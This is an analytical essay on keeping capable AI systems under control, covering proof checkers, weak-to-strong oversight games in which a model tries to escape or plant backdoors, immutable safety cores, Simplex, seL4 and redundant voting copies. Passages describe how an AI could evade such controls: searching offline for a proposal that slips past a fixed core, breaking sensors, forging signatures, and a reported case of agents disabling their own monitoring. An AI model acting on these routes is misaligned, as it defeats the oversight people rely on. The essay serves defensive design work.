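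In the grid example, the AI would submit its new forecasting module with a proof that the grid's frequency will stay within limits. The controller checks the proof line by line. If a line doesn't follow, or the proof is too long to check in the time allowed, the controller rejects the module and the old one keeps running. The controller doesn't need to know how the module works or be able to write one like it. It doesn't need to trust the AI either, since the check catches an invalid step whether the AI made it deliberately or by mistake.

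Such a checker can be tiny compared with the AI. The core of HOL Light, John Harrison's proof checker, has fewer than 500 lines of code, and every proof it accepts has to go through those lines. This is a counterexample to the idea that a controller must be as capable as what it controls.

The controller only has to decide whether a given text is a valid proof of safety, and a program can always do that. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the controller never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. But it refuses some safe programs, either because they have no proof in its formal system or because their proofs are too long to find or check. Gumbau Mezquita notes that proof-carrying code likewise prevents the AI from taking legitimate, safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The AI also has to wait for the controller to finish checking each new version, because a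 version that starts running earlier would act for a while without a certificate.

He also objects that a series of separate certificates never adds up to a lasting guarantee. The objection holds for prediction, since nobody can know in advance whether the AI's next proposal will be acceptable, but the controller doesn't have to predict that. If the first version has a valid proof, and the controller only replaces a version with another that has one, then every version that runs has a valid proof. This is a lasting guarantee, as long as the checker works and stays in place, and the AI can't get around it. (Replacing the checker with a better one is harder, because Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.) The proofs don't guarantee progress, though, and the AI may go years without another acceptable upgrade.

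Suppose the grid AI proposes 1,000 upgrades a year, of which 990 are safe, and it can prove 60% of the safe ones. A controller that requires proofs would accept 594 upgrades and refuse the other 396 safe ones, along with all ten unsafe ones. A controller that doesn't require proofs, misses 10% of errors and raises no false alarms would accept all 990 safe upgrades and, on average, one unsafe one. Requiring proofs probably isn't worth losing 396 safe upgrades if the unsafe one might black out a region for an hour, but it seems well worth it if the unsafe one might kill everyone. However, a company that requires proofs may fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

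Refusing must also be safe. If the controller rejects a better forecasting module, the old one keeps running and little is lost. But rejecting an urgent instruction during a heatwave because the proof hasn't arrived may cause a blackout. The designers therefore need a fallback that stays safe for long enough, and they need to prove that it does.

### Somebody still has to write the specification

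A proof shows that a program meets its specification in a particular model of the world. It doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. For the grid, "the frequency stays between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz" is fairly easy to state precisely. "No hospital loses power" needs a model of the network, including any cables missing from the map. "Nobody comes to harm" would need a formal account of human bodies and what harms them, which nobody has written.

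The model can be wrong as well. Suppose it leaves out the effect of forecasts on demand. The AI might then prove, without any logical mistake, that its new module keeps the frequency within limits, but the proof would hold only for a grid where forecasts don't affect demand. After launch, factories start planning their production around the published forecasts, demand jumps in the hours the module had forecast to be quiet, and the frequency drops.

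A small checker can therefore determine whether the program meets the specification, but not whether the specification is good. Flaws in the specification are design errors, and a more intelligent checker would miss them too if it had the same specification and the same model. So a controller may need much less intelligence than the AI to enforce a standard, though the people who write the standard may need as much intelligence as they can get.

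### Guards and Houdinis

Much of what AIs do has no formal specification, so the overseer has to rely on judgment. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones. Many pairs of models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight.

They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

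p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are the ratings of Houdini and Guard in that game. If they are equal, the Guard wins half the time, and if Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared each model's rating in the game with its general capability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

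In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a harmful function in a working program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens. The last column of the table below gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the most capable Houdini's general capability is 400 points above the first Guard's.

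| Game | Who gains more from general capability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate has the best figure, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The other three figures are poor and get worse as the capability gap widens. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a similar earlier finding that weak models can judge strong ones successfully in some conditions but fail when the gap is too large.

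These percentages take into account chains of overseers. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the most capable model. Engels and colleagues measured single contests, fitted straight lines to the ratings, and calculated how a chain with the best number of steps would do, without running any chains.

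In a made-up example, the AI at the top is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. The game favours Guards by 400 points when a Guard and a Houdini have equal general capability. Each extra point of general capability adds one point of skill in either role.

| Steps in the chain | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
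| 3 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| 6 | 82.3% | 31.0% |

Shorter steps are easier, but every one of them has to succeed, because a model that fools its overseer goes on to oversee the next model. Four steps are best here, and the whole chain still fails two times out of three. A chain of overseers helps only when the task already favours the overseer. If the task favours neither side, a chain makes things worse. With a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each and about 6% of the time together.

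A developer will probably also have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If any failure is permanent, keeping control for twenty generations with 90% probability requires a failure rate of at most about 0.5% per generation. The failure rates in all four games are far higher.

There are good reasons not to read the percentages as forecasts. The players were language models available in early 2025, and the Houdinis were following instructions to misbehave. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and assumes that the fitted lines never level off. The second assumption is doubtful for Backdoor Code, where more capable Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no better at fooling the Guard. The share of backdoors that work can't exceed 100%, so that advantage should eventually run out. In the contests the models actually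 played, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards.

### Where does control break down?

Petillo's formula for an AI's benefit to the world, y = xᵃ − xᵇ, describes the same kind of race. As capability x rises, control grows as xᵃ and the surface that needs controlling grows as xᵇ. The pessimists expect b to be larger than a.

In a comment under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a defender of substrate-needs convergence gives a reason to expect this. More intelligence requires more components, and the number of ways they can interact grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If the power of control grows with the number of components and the surface grows with the number of pairs, then a is 1 and b is about 2.

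Designers can limit these interactions, though. If each component may exchange data with at most five others, a thousand components have at most 2,500 connections, and that maximum grows only in proportion to the number of components. A controller can enforce such a limit by refusing any connection that isn't on its list. But it can't refuse the effects that worry Landry most, such as heat or the reactions of people who read the AI's output, because they travel outside the approved channels.

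Suppose b is larger than a anyway. In Petillo's formula, the benefit falls to zero at x = 1 whatever the exponents are, and he argues that an AI below that level would be too weak to do anything significant, such as preventing the construction of other AIs. But nothing in the formula tells us how capable an AI with x = 1 is. Its place on the scale comes from the silent assumption that control and the surface to be controlled are equally large at that point. Suppose control starts with an advantage c:

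y = c·xᵃ − xᵇ

The benefit is zero when c·xᵃ = xᵇ. Dividing both sides by xᵃ gives xᵇ⁻ᵃ = c, so the break-even point is

x = c^(1/(b − a))

With c = 100 and b − a = 0.2, the break-even point is 100⁵, or 10¹⁰. An AI could become ten billion times as capable as one with x = 1 before it did more harm than good. If a is 1 and b is 1.2, the net benefit keeps rising until x is about four billion. If b − a is 1 instead, with the same c, the break-even point is only 100. If control starts at a disadvantage, with c = 0.5 and b − a = 0.2, the break-even point is about 0.03.

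Petillo's qualitative conclusion still holds for any positive c. If b stays larger than a and capability keeps growing, control eventually fails. But the formula alone doesn't determine the capability level at which this happens, which could be below that of the systems people use today or beyond what physics allows.

Finding it would require measuring the exponents and the constant, and the Elo lines roughly illustrate what those measurements might look like. On a logarithmic scale, c·xᵃ and xᵇ become straight lines with slopes a and b, and c determines how far apart they start. In Backdoor Code, Guards start ahead but Houdinis gain faster, which is the pattern Petillo fears. In the other three games, Engels and colleagues found that the Guards had the steeper slope, which corresponds to a > b. Game ratings don't measure benefits to the world, so these slopes can't be put directly into the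 formula. But they suggest that the sign of b − a varies from task to task, and designers have some choice over which task they give the controller.

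## How an immutable core is meant to stop the regress

In the grid example, an immutable core could be a small sealed box on the only cable between the AI and the power stations. Its program and reference stay as they were on launch day. Every order to the stations and every proposed change to the AI's code goes through the box, which can approve it, block it, or reset the AI to the last version that passed. The AI can send messages to the box but can't write to its memory. If the box fails, the cable stops carrying signals and the grid falls back on its old automatic controls.

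*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar box for self-driving cars. The AI runs on a separate device with no direct connection to the steering or the brakes. It can send commands only to a "rule enforcement module", which is a simple program. The module passes on commands that comply with its rules and replaces the others with a safe alternative, which may be to do nothing.

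Immutable cores already exist in software. The research agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) improves itself by editing its own code, and a separate program, the kernel, grades the results. The kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a kernel file, and it holds an edit for review if the agent seems to improve by a suspiciously large amount. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends this kind of separation in general. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to propose new skills but not to change the security tests.

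### The premise it denies

The regress argument starts from the premise that whatever can err needs a corrector. An immutable core is meant to be an exception for design errors, because people correct its design before launch and then stop. Its program and reference stay fixed after that, so no later rewrite can add a mistake that the inspectors had no chance to catch. The core can still err, because the inspectors may have overlooked mistakes that were already there.

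Some made-up numbers illustrate the modest claim. If a controller takes 100 patches a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a serious design error, the chance that at least one patch has introduced such an error is 63% after ten years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A core that had a 5% chance of containing a serious error when it passed inspection still has a 5% chance ten years later. If such an error has a 10% chance of causing harm in any given year, the overall chance that the core has caused harm is 3.3% after ten years and never exceeds 5%, however long the machine runs.

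The comparison is slightly biased against the first controller, because patches also remove errors. It also assumes that the world won't change after the core is designed. It leaves out physical faults, too. A bit in the core's memory can be corrupted, as in any other memory, and someone or something has to repair it.

### What exactly stays fixed

The guarantee an immutable core gives depends on which part of it designers make unchangeable: its program, its reference, its hardware or, if it contains a neural network, its weights (the numbers learned in training).

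| What stays fixed | What this guarantees | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The same input and the same reference give the same verdict as on launch day | The reference |
| Reference | The standard stays the same | The program that applies it |
| Trained weights | The network responds to the same complete input as it did in testing | Memories, instructions and tools that shape the input |
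| Hardware | No message can rewire the circuits | The circuits' physical condition |

In Wang and colleagues' design, the program cannot be changed, but people can update the rules. An official signs new rules digitally on a terminal kept offline and switched off except during signing. The module runs only rules with a valid signature. Because the rules can be updated, they only need to be good enough for current and near-future risks. However, the module will also run a bad rule if its signature is valid.

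The scheme works only if the AI cannot forge a signature. Wang and colleagues calculate that if each of the world's 8 billion people had a 128-core computer, finding a 256-bit key by trial and error would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. They infer that even an infinitely intelligent AI could do no better than try the keys one by one. That inference is too strong, because nobody has proved that problems such as factoring large numbers have no quick solution, and a good enough mathematician might find one. A core with a permanently fixed signature method would then keep accepting forged rules.

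Fixed weights are easy to overrate as a form of immutability. *Layered Mutability* (2026) divides a long-running AI agent into five layers that can change. Its motivating case, an agent called Aineko, has several kinds of memory, acts on the internet and can edit the files that describe its own character. The weights of an agent like this could stay the same for a year while its behaviour changed every day, because the text going into the network would change. If the core contains a neural network with fixed weights, inspectors also can't read those weights line by line, so they would have to rely on tests, despite their limits.

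Other proposals put the fixed part inside the AI. *Countermind* (2025) proposes an AI that modifies its own algorithms but keeps its security policies and principles in read-only clusters, which the paper compares to a genetic code. The forum post *If it can learn it, it can unlearn it* puts prohibitions and the evaluation of harm in an unchangeable layer of firmware with a veto over the layers that learn. The veto is useful if every action has to pass through it. But a read-only principle inside a changing system depends on changeable parts both for its information and to carry out its verdict, so the AI could leave the principle untouched and stop consulting it. The box on the cable avoids this because the AI has no other way to reach the power stations.

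### Does something have to stay fixed for ever?

*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) suggests that every self-modifying system contains an unchanging part, whether or not its designers want one. In Perrier's account, one part of the system always modifies another, and the part doing the modifying must stay unmodified "at least for the duration of change". Perrier calls this unmodified part a supplement, a term borrowed from the philosopher Jacques Derrida.

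The paper expresses this in algebra. A feature of the system survives an update if applying the update and filtering out every state that lacks the feature give the same result in either order. For example, the feature might be "the stored limit is 50.2 hertz". An update that only improves the forecasts passes this test because it leaves the limit unchanged. An update that raises the limit from 50.2 to 50.3 fails. If we filter first, a state with a limit of 50.2 is kept, and the update then changes its limit to 50.3. If we update first, the limit is already 50.3 when we filter, so the state is removed.

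None of this requires the *same* part to stay fixed forever. In a system with two halves, the left half could rewrite the right half every Monday, and the right half could rewrite the left half every Tuesday. One half stays fixed during each change, but by Wednesday there may be nothing left of the original system.

Perrier acknowledges that in the paper's most extreme class of systems, which can change even the tests they use to tell their own features apart, anything we treat as fixed may change at the next update.

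The paper also repeats an earlier observation about the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Anyone who builds one has to choose between an endless loop of evaluators and declaring one part fixed "by fiat". An immutable core is the second option. The two halves that take turns also avoid the endless loop, but each half inherits whatever mistakes the other wrote into it, and anyone vouching for the system has to inspect it again every week. A permanent core needs only one inspection, which is a good reason to choose it, but Perrier's argument doesn't show that it is the only way out.

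### Simplex: a simple controller guards a complex one

For decades, engineers have used small, trusted controllers to guard large, untrusted ones. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha sums up as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces it with a sorting problem.

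Bubble sort is a slow method that swaps neighbouring items until they are all in order, and it is simple enough to prove correct. Suppose we also have a fast program that is too complicated to verify. Sha lets the fast program run first, but it may only move items, so it can't add, delete or alter any. A verified program then checks whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

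For a list of 1,000 items, bubble sort needs up to about 500,000 comparisons, a good fast program about 10,000, and the checker 999. The user usually gets nearly the full speed of the fast program, and at worst gets a slow but correct answer. This holds for any fast program, including one nobody has written yet. Sha points out that it would hold even if a human did the sorting.

Aircraft and power grids lack such a convenient test, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the correct one. Simplex checks something easier, which is whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car heading for a wall. The car hasn't crashed as long as it is in front of the wall, but it is only safe if it can still stop. With speed v and braking power b, stopping takes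 a distance of v²/(2b), so the safe states are those in which the distance d to the wall satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is 25 metres. If the core checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the core has to brake by the time the wall is 27 metres away, or slightly earlier if the AI might be accelerating. The core can work this out from the speed, the distance and one formula, without any information about where the car is going or why the AI is driving at a wall.

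Hobbs and colleagues' most important conclusion for the regress is that the core doesn't become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to verify it again when the main controller changes. The braking formula, for example, would still be correct even if the AI rewrote itself every night.

The Boeing 777 uses the same idea. Its normal controller runs sophisticated software that was new when the aircraft was introduced. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which pilots had relied on for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

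A related system on the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, has saved lives. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is its only manoeuvre on the F-16. Its timing comes from a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that a rescue isn't a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system could therefore apply the pilots' judgment two decades later, when nobody on board was conscious.

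But the F-16 system defers to the pilot in ways that a core can't copy. The pilot can switch the system off, and it doesn't intervene if a subsystem it depends on has failed. This is sensible when a trained human normally flies the plane. A core for the grid AI has to intervene by default when a sensor fails. Otherwise, the AI it is meant to restrain would control the grid whenever a sensor failed, and would have a reason to break sensors.

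Simplex also assumes that its guard works, meaning the safety controller and the module that decides when to switch to it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the system stays safe only if both execute correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that moves both onto a separate chip, so that malware in the complex controller can't reach them. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace a proof that the backup controller is safe. This brings the part that people have to get right before launch closer to the checker alone. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks keep groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

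### seL4: what a proof covers

If the core and the AI share a computer, the operating system's kernel has to stop the AI from writing to the core's memory. The kernel decides which programs may use which memory and devices, so a bug in it could let the AI change the core.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of a small kernel called seL4 always follows its specification. As far as they knew, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. Later proofs extended the result to the binary code that the processor runs, and showed that the specification enforces certain kinds of security on some configurations. The most important of these for an immutable core is integrity, which means that a program can't modify data without authorisation.

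The seL4 project reports that more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the code that starts the machine. This is good evidence that proofs of this kind work, and also that faults turn up in code the proofs don't cover.

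seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out where that is. The proofs take for granted that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, and they leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They assume that the hardware works as advertised and that nobody has tampered with it. If a cosmic ray changes the memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. They also assume that no device writes directly to memory in ways the kernel can't control. A network card with that ability could overwrite the kernel, so its driver needs a proof of its own. If the AI controls the network card, this assumption looks like the one to worry about.

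People can also misconfigure the kernel. The integrity proof requires that isolated programs don't have permission to write to each other's memory. If an engineer gives the AI permission to write to the core, the kernel will allow it to, and the proof will still be valid.

seL4's developers still run hundreds of tests after every change to the code, partly because a proof can't establish whether the specification is what they intended. seL4 is small and has strong proofs, but its developers keep revising it and proving the new versions. Its record supports making a core small enough to verify, but it isn't evidence that anyone can write a core once and leave it unchanged for a century.

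A program called Isabelle/HOL checks the proof, and its designers kept the part that people have to trust as small as they could. A separate, smaller tool can check its proofs again. After a step or two, this chain of checks ends in assumptions about the physical world, which, according to the seL4 paper, no verification method can remove entirely.

### What a fixed core leaves open

Immutability preserves mistakes as faithfully as it preserves everything else. The *Infinity Machine* team found that the main remaining risk lay in the tests their operator had written. Two of the programs that checked the agent's answers were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. If those programs had been part of a core that even the operator couldn't change, they would have stayed exploitable. (Whether people should be able to amend a core is a separate problem, since whatever lets an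 operator in might let others in too.)

A lasting mistake is more dangerous when an intelligent system is looking for it. Suppose one proposal in 100,000 would slip past the grid controller because of a flaw in its program. If the AI submits 1,000 proposals a year without trying to exploit anything, the chance that at least one gets through in ten years is about 9.5%. But because the core never changes, an AI with a copy of the program could try a million proposals on its own computer, almost certainly find one that gets through, and submit only that one.

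*Infinity Machine* deals with this by keeping the kernel's code where the agent can't read it. But secrets are hard to keep for decades, and Wang and colleagues assume from the start that the AI has the full source code. On that assumption, it is little comfort that a small flaw is rare.

The reference can also become wrong without anybody changing it. Say the grid core has a list of hospitals that must never lose power, and the list is complete in 2026. A new hospital opens in 2031, and the core allows a change that cuts off the hospital's power, although the core's memory is the same as at launch. This is a design error by the definition used so far, and the core acquired it after launch. The claim that an unchanging core gets no new design errors is therefore true only of errors that come from changes to the core, because changes in the world can cause others. A more general rule, such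 as "no building registered as a hospital may lose power", would last longer, but the core would then have to read a register that somebody else maintains.

How quickly a reference goes out of date depends a good deal on what it covers. The braking formula will still be correct in 500 years, while a list of hospitals may be out of date by next spring. Designers who want a core to last therefore have a reason to stick to physics, but many of the harms people worry about are hard to describe in physical terms.

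Hardware decays too. The post *Designing for perpetual control* compares a controller that has to work forever to a perpetual motion machine, since its builders must hope that its parts will keep functioning as they interact with their surroundings. The comparison is a useful warning but doesn't prove much, because a perpetual motion machine fails by having to run without outside energy, whereas a core can draw on an outside power supply and a store of spare parts. Somebody or something still has to notice when parts need replacing and fit the new ones, and the usual answer is to have redundant copies.

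Finally, a core senses and acts through equipment that changes even if the core doesn't. In the car, worn tyres might reduce the braking power from 8 to 5 and so lengthen the real stopping distance to 40 metres. The core still brakes 27 metres from the wall, exactly as its program requires, and the car hits the wall at about 11 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues point out that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs far enough from it. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by assuming weaker brakes from the start, but the car will then stop too early for most of its life.

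The same goes for the equipment that gives the core information. A navigation fault in the F-16 could in principle make the rescue system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the designers added tests to catch such faults. An AI may change this equipment itself. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

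A core can guard against some sensor failures by requiring a regular signal from every sensor, so that silence counts as an alarm, and by rejecting readings outside a reasonable range. These checks would catch a frequency meter that goes dead or reports 5,000 hertz, but not one that reports a steady 50 while the grid is running at 48.

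## Redundant copies as the core's error correction

An immutable core still runs on ordinary chips, and chips fail. The usual remedy is to run several copies and let them correct one another. Suppose the sealed box on the grid's cable contains five computers, each with its own copy of the core, and a cosmic ray changes the frequency limit in the third copy from 50.2 hertz to 58.2. Every hour the copies compare their memories. Four of them have 50.2, so the third copy replaces its own number with theirs, without help from a sixth machine.

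A repairer with the original blueprint could also correct errors, but the blueprint would have to be stored in memory that also decays. Voting among the copies uses the majority version in place of a blueprint. This suits a core that never changes, because its copies should always be identical and any difference is a fault. If the program kept rewriting itself, one copy might differ because it had received an update before the others, and the vote would undo the update.

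Voting on each bit works better than voting on whole programs. If each of the five copies has one flipped bit in a different place, no two copies are identical, so a vote on whole programs has no winner. But four of the five copies are still correct at each damaged place, so a bit-by-bit vote restores them all.

The voting also has to continue for as long as the core runs. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how quickly a single memory forgets if nothing repairs it. When each cycle has a probability ε of flipping the stored bit, the chance that the bit is right after s cycles is

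½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ

With ε = 0.001, this is 57% after a thousand cycles, little better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Peter Gács (1986) made the general point that information stored anywhere in an unreliable computer decays, so the computer has to maintain it actively.

### Who corrects the voter?

The component that counts the votes can also fail. If a single chip counts for all five copies and makes a mistake once in a thousand hours, the core will go wrong about that often, however good the copies are. Von Neumann also noticed that a machine whose answer comes from a single final component can't be more reliable than that component.

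One solution is to give each copy its own counter. All five copies send their memories to all five counters, and each counter corrects only its own copy. If a counter makes a single error, it corrupts one copy, which is corrected an hour later using the others. If a counter fails permanently, its copy keeps losing votes, so the technicians know which unit to replace.

Von Neumann calculated how well this can work when nothing in the machine is fully reliable. Suppose three machines feed a voter, each machine is wrong with probability η, and the voter gives the opposite of the majority with probability ε. The voter's output is then wrong with probability

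η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where the second bracket is the chance that at least two of the three machines are wrong. Let the voter err 1% of the time and the machines 10% of the time. After one round of voting the error rate is 3.7%. If three such outputs feed another voter, it falls to 1.4%, then to 1.06%, and it settles at about 1.03%. So errors stop accumulating, and the final rate is barely above the voter's own. With voters that err 20% of the time, the same procedure makes things worse: the rate goes from 10% to 22%, then 27%, and creeps towards 50%. The dividing line is a voter that errs one time in six.

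A whole computer is harder to protect than a single signal. Von Neumann's first construction for arbitrary circuits needed components that err less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly tripled the number of parts with each step in the calculation. A calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, slightly more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

His better method, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of wires. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. Between the steps of the calculation, the machine shuffles the wires and feeds them in threes to a large number of small voters. With perfect voters, a bundle with 10% of its wires wrong would have 2.8% wrong after one round and 0.2% after two. Real voters add errors of their own, but one bad voter affects only a tiny part of the bundle, and the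 next round cleans up after it. Provided each component errs less than about 1.07% of the time, designers can make the whole machine as reliable as they like by using wider bundles. With components that err 0.5% of the time, an editor's recalculation of von Neumann's table gives these figures:

| Wires in each bundle | Chance that an operation malfunctions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
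| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

This was hopeless with vacuum tubes. A machine with 2,500 of them would have needed 14,000 copies of every part to run for eight hours between errors. But the result showed that unreliable parts can make a reliable machine. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) showed the same for computers that work on stored information, including their memory.

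Multiplexing answers the regress objection for physical faults. The objection depends on correction running one way, with some corrector at the top that nothing else corrects. In a multiplexed machine, the voters correct one another's mistakes, so none of them is at the top. They can be imperfect, and nothing better has to certify them, as long as they err independently and less often than the threshold.

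The core also has to act on the world, and a single switch between the AI and the power stations would bring back the problem of the last component. Engineers can avoid this by using the wiring to count the votes. If each copy of the core operates its own relay, the cable can run through ten parallel paths, one for every set of three relays, with the three in series along each path. A command then gets through only if at least three of the five copies approve it. A relay that welds shut has the same effect as one copy that always votes to approve.

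### When a faulty copy sends conflicting messages

So far, a faulty copy has sent the same wrong number to every recipient. A worse fault makes it send different numbers to different copies. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem using generals who are besieging a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, and the loyal generals must still agree on a plan.

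Three copies can't tolerate even one such fault. Suppose copy A reads a meter and reports to copies B and C whether the grid is safe.

- In one case, A works and tells both of them "safe", but C is faulty and tells B that it heard "unsafe".
- In another case, A is faulty and tells B "safe" and C "unsafe", and C truthfully passes on what it heard.

B receives the same messages in both cases. It should follow A in the first case, so it must also follow A in the second. By the same reasoning, C must follow A too. In the second case, B therefore acts on "safe" and C on "unsafe", although both work correctly.

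A fourth copy solves the problem. A sends its reading to the other three, each of them relays what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three reports. If A works and one of the others misreports A's reading, the remaining two each have two correct reports out of three. If A sends a different reading to each, the other three still have the same set of reports and so reach the same result. Lamport and colleagues proved that, in general, tolerating f faults of this kind takes at least 3f + 1 copies.

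The five copies in the box can therefore outvote two that are simply wrong, but they can tolerate only one that sends conflicting messages. Tolerating two would take seven copies. The bound disappears if the copies sign their messages and no copy can forge another's signature, because C then can't misreport what A sent. A random fault is very unlikely to produce a valid signature, but an intelligent attacker might find a way to forge one. A core meant to restrain such an attacker therefore probably shouldn't rely on signatures to get by with fewer copies.

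### A million hours

Suppose each of the five copies fails with probability 0.001 in any given hour, and the vote repairs all failed copies at the end of the hour. The core loses its majority only if at least three copies fail in the same hour. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the probability is about

10 × 0.001³ = 10⁻⁸

Over a million hours, or 114 years, the total risk is about 1%.

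The repairs matter as much as the number of copies. Without repairs, each copy would have a 63% chance of having failed after a thousand hours, and the chance that at least three of the five had failed would be 74%, so five copies would by then be less reliable than one.

A common cause, assumed here to have a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, could also make all the copies fail at once. It might be a flood, a power surge, a defect in a whole batch of chips, or a technician who loads the wrong file into all five computers.

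| Copies | Majority lost in a given hour (independent faults) | Lost within a million hours (independent faults) | Lost within a million hours (with the common cause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0035% | over 99.99% |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00001% | over 99.99% |

With five copies, the common cause is a thousand times more likely than three separate failures in the same hour, and it occurs after about eleven years on average. Adding copies does not make it less likely. Von Neumann's formulas also depend on faults being independent. For three inputs that are each wrong 1% of the time, independence limits the chance of a wrong majority to about 0.03%. Without independence, the limit he could guarantee was 3%, which is worse than having one input. He called his assumption of independent faults unrealistic because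 a component's failure rate can depend on its history, its surroundings and the state of the rest of the machine.

To get back to a total risk of about 2% over a million hours, engineers would have to make the common cause a thousand times rarer. They could put the copies in different cities, with separate power supplies and chips from different factories. But it would be hard to show that this had worked. To be 95% confident that an event happens less than once in 100 million hours, they would have to watch for 300 million hours without seeing it. That is 34,000 years, or 34 years with a thousand sets of copies running side by side. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, no feasible experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs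 fail independently.

### Running for ever

Proponents of substrate-needs convergence are right that a core with any fixed failure rate eventually fails. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, the risk of failure is 1% after a million hours, 63% after 100 million and over 99.99% after a billion. But in practice the proponents have a timescale of hundreds of years in mind, and over a thousand years seven copies with independent faults have a total risk of only 0.03%.

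The core can also keep adding copies. Suppose it starts with five and adds two more each time its age reaches another power of ten, beginning at a million hours. Each stage lasts ten times as long as everything before it put together, give or take, but two extra copies make a lost majority at least 250 times less likely in any given hour. The risks are then:

- first million hours, five copies: 1%
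- up to 10 million hours, seven copies: 0.03%
- up to 100 million hours, nine copies: 0.001%

Each later stage adds at most 1/25 as much risk as the stage before it, so the total stays below 1.1% however long the core runs. After a trillion hours (over 100 million years), the core would have reached only 19 copies.

Each extra pair of copies divides the risk by a large factor, so the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of time. Von Neumann conjectured a similar rule for his bundles of wires. He thought that preserving a bit for s steps with a failure probability of at most η would need no more than C ln(s/η) wires, with C around 500 for components that err 0.5% of the time. At a 1% risk, this is about 9,200 wires for a million steps and 16,100 for a trillion.

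All of this still requires the copies to fail independently. If a flood that destroys every copy is equally likely each year, it will eventually happen. Such common causes of failure have to become rarer as the core ages, quickly enough that their total probability also stays small.

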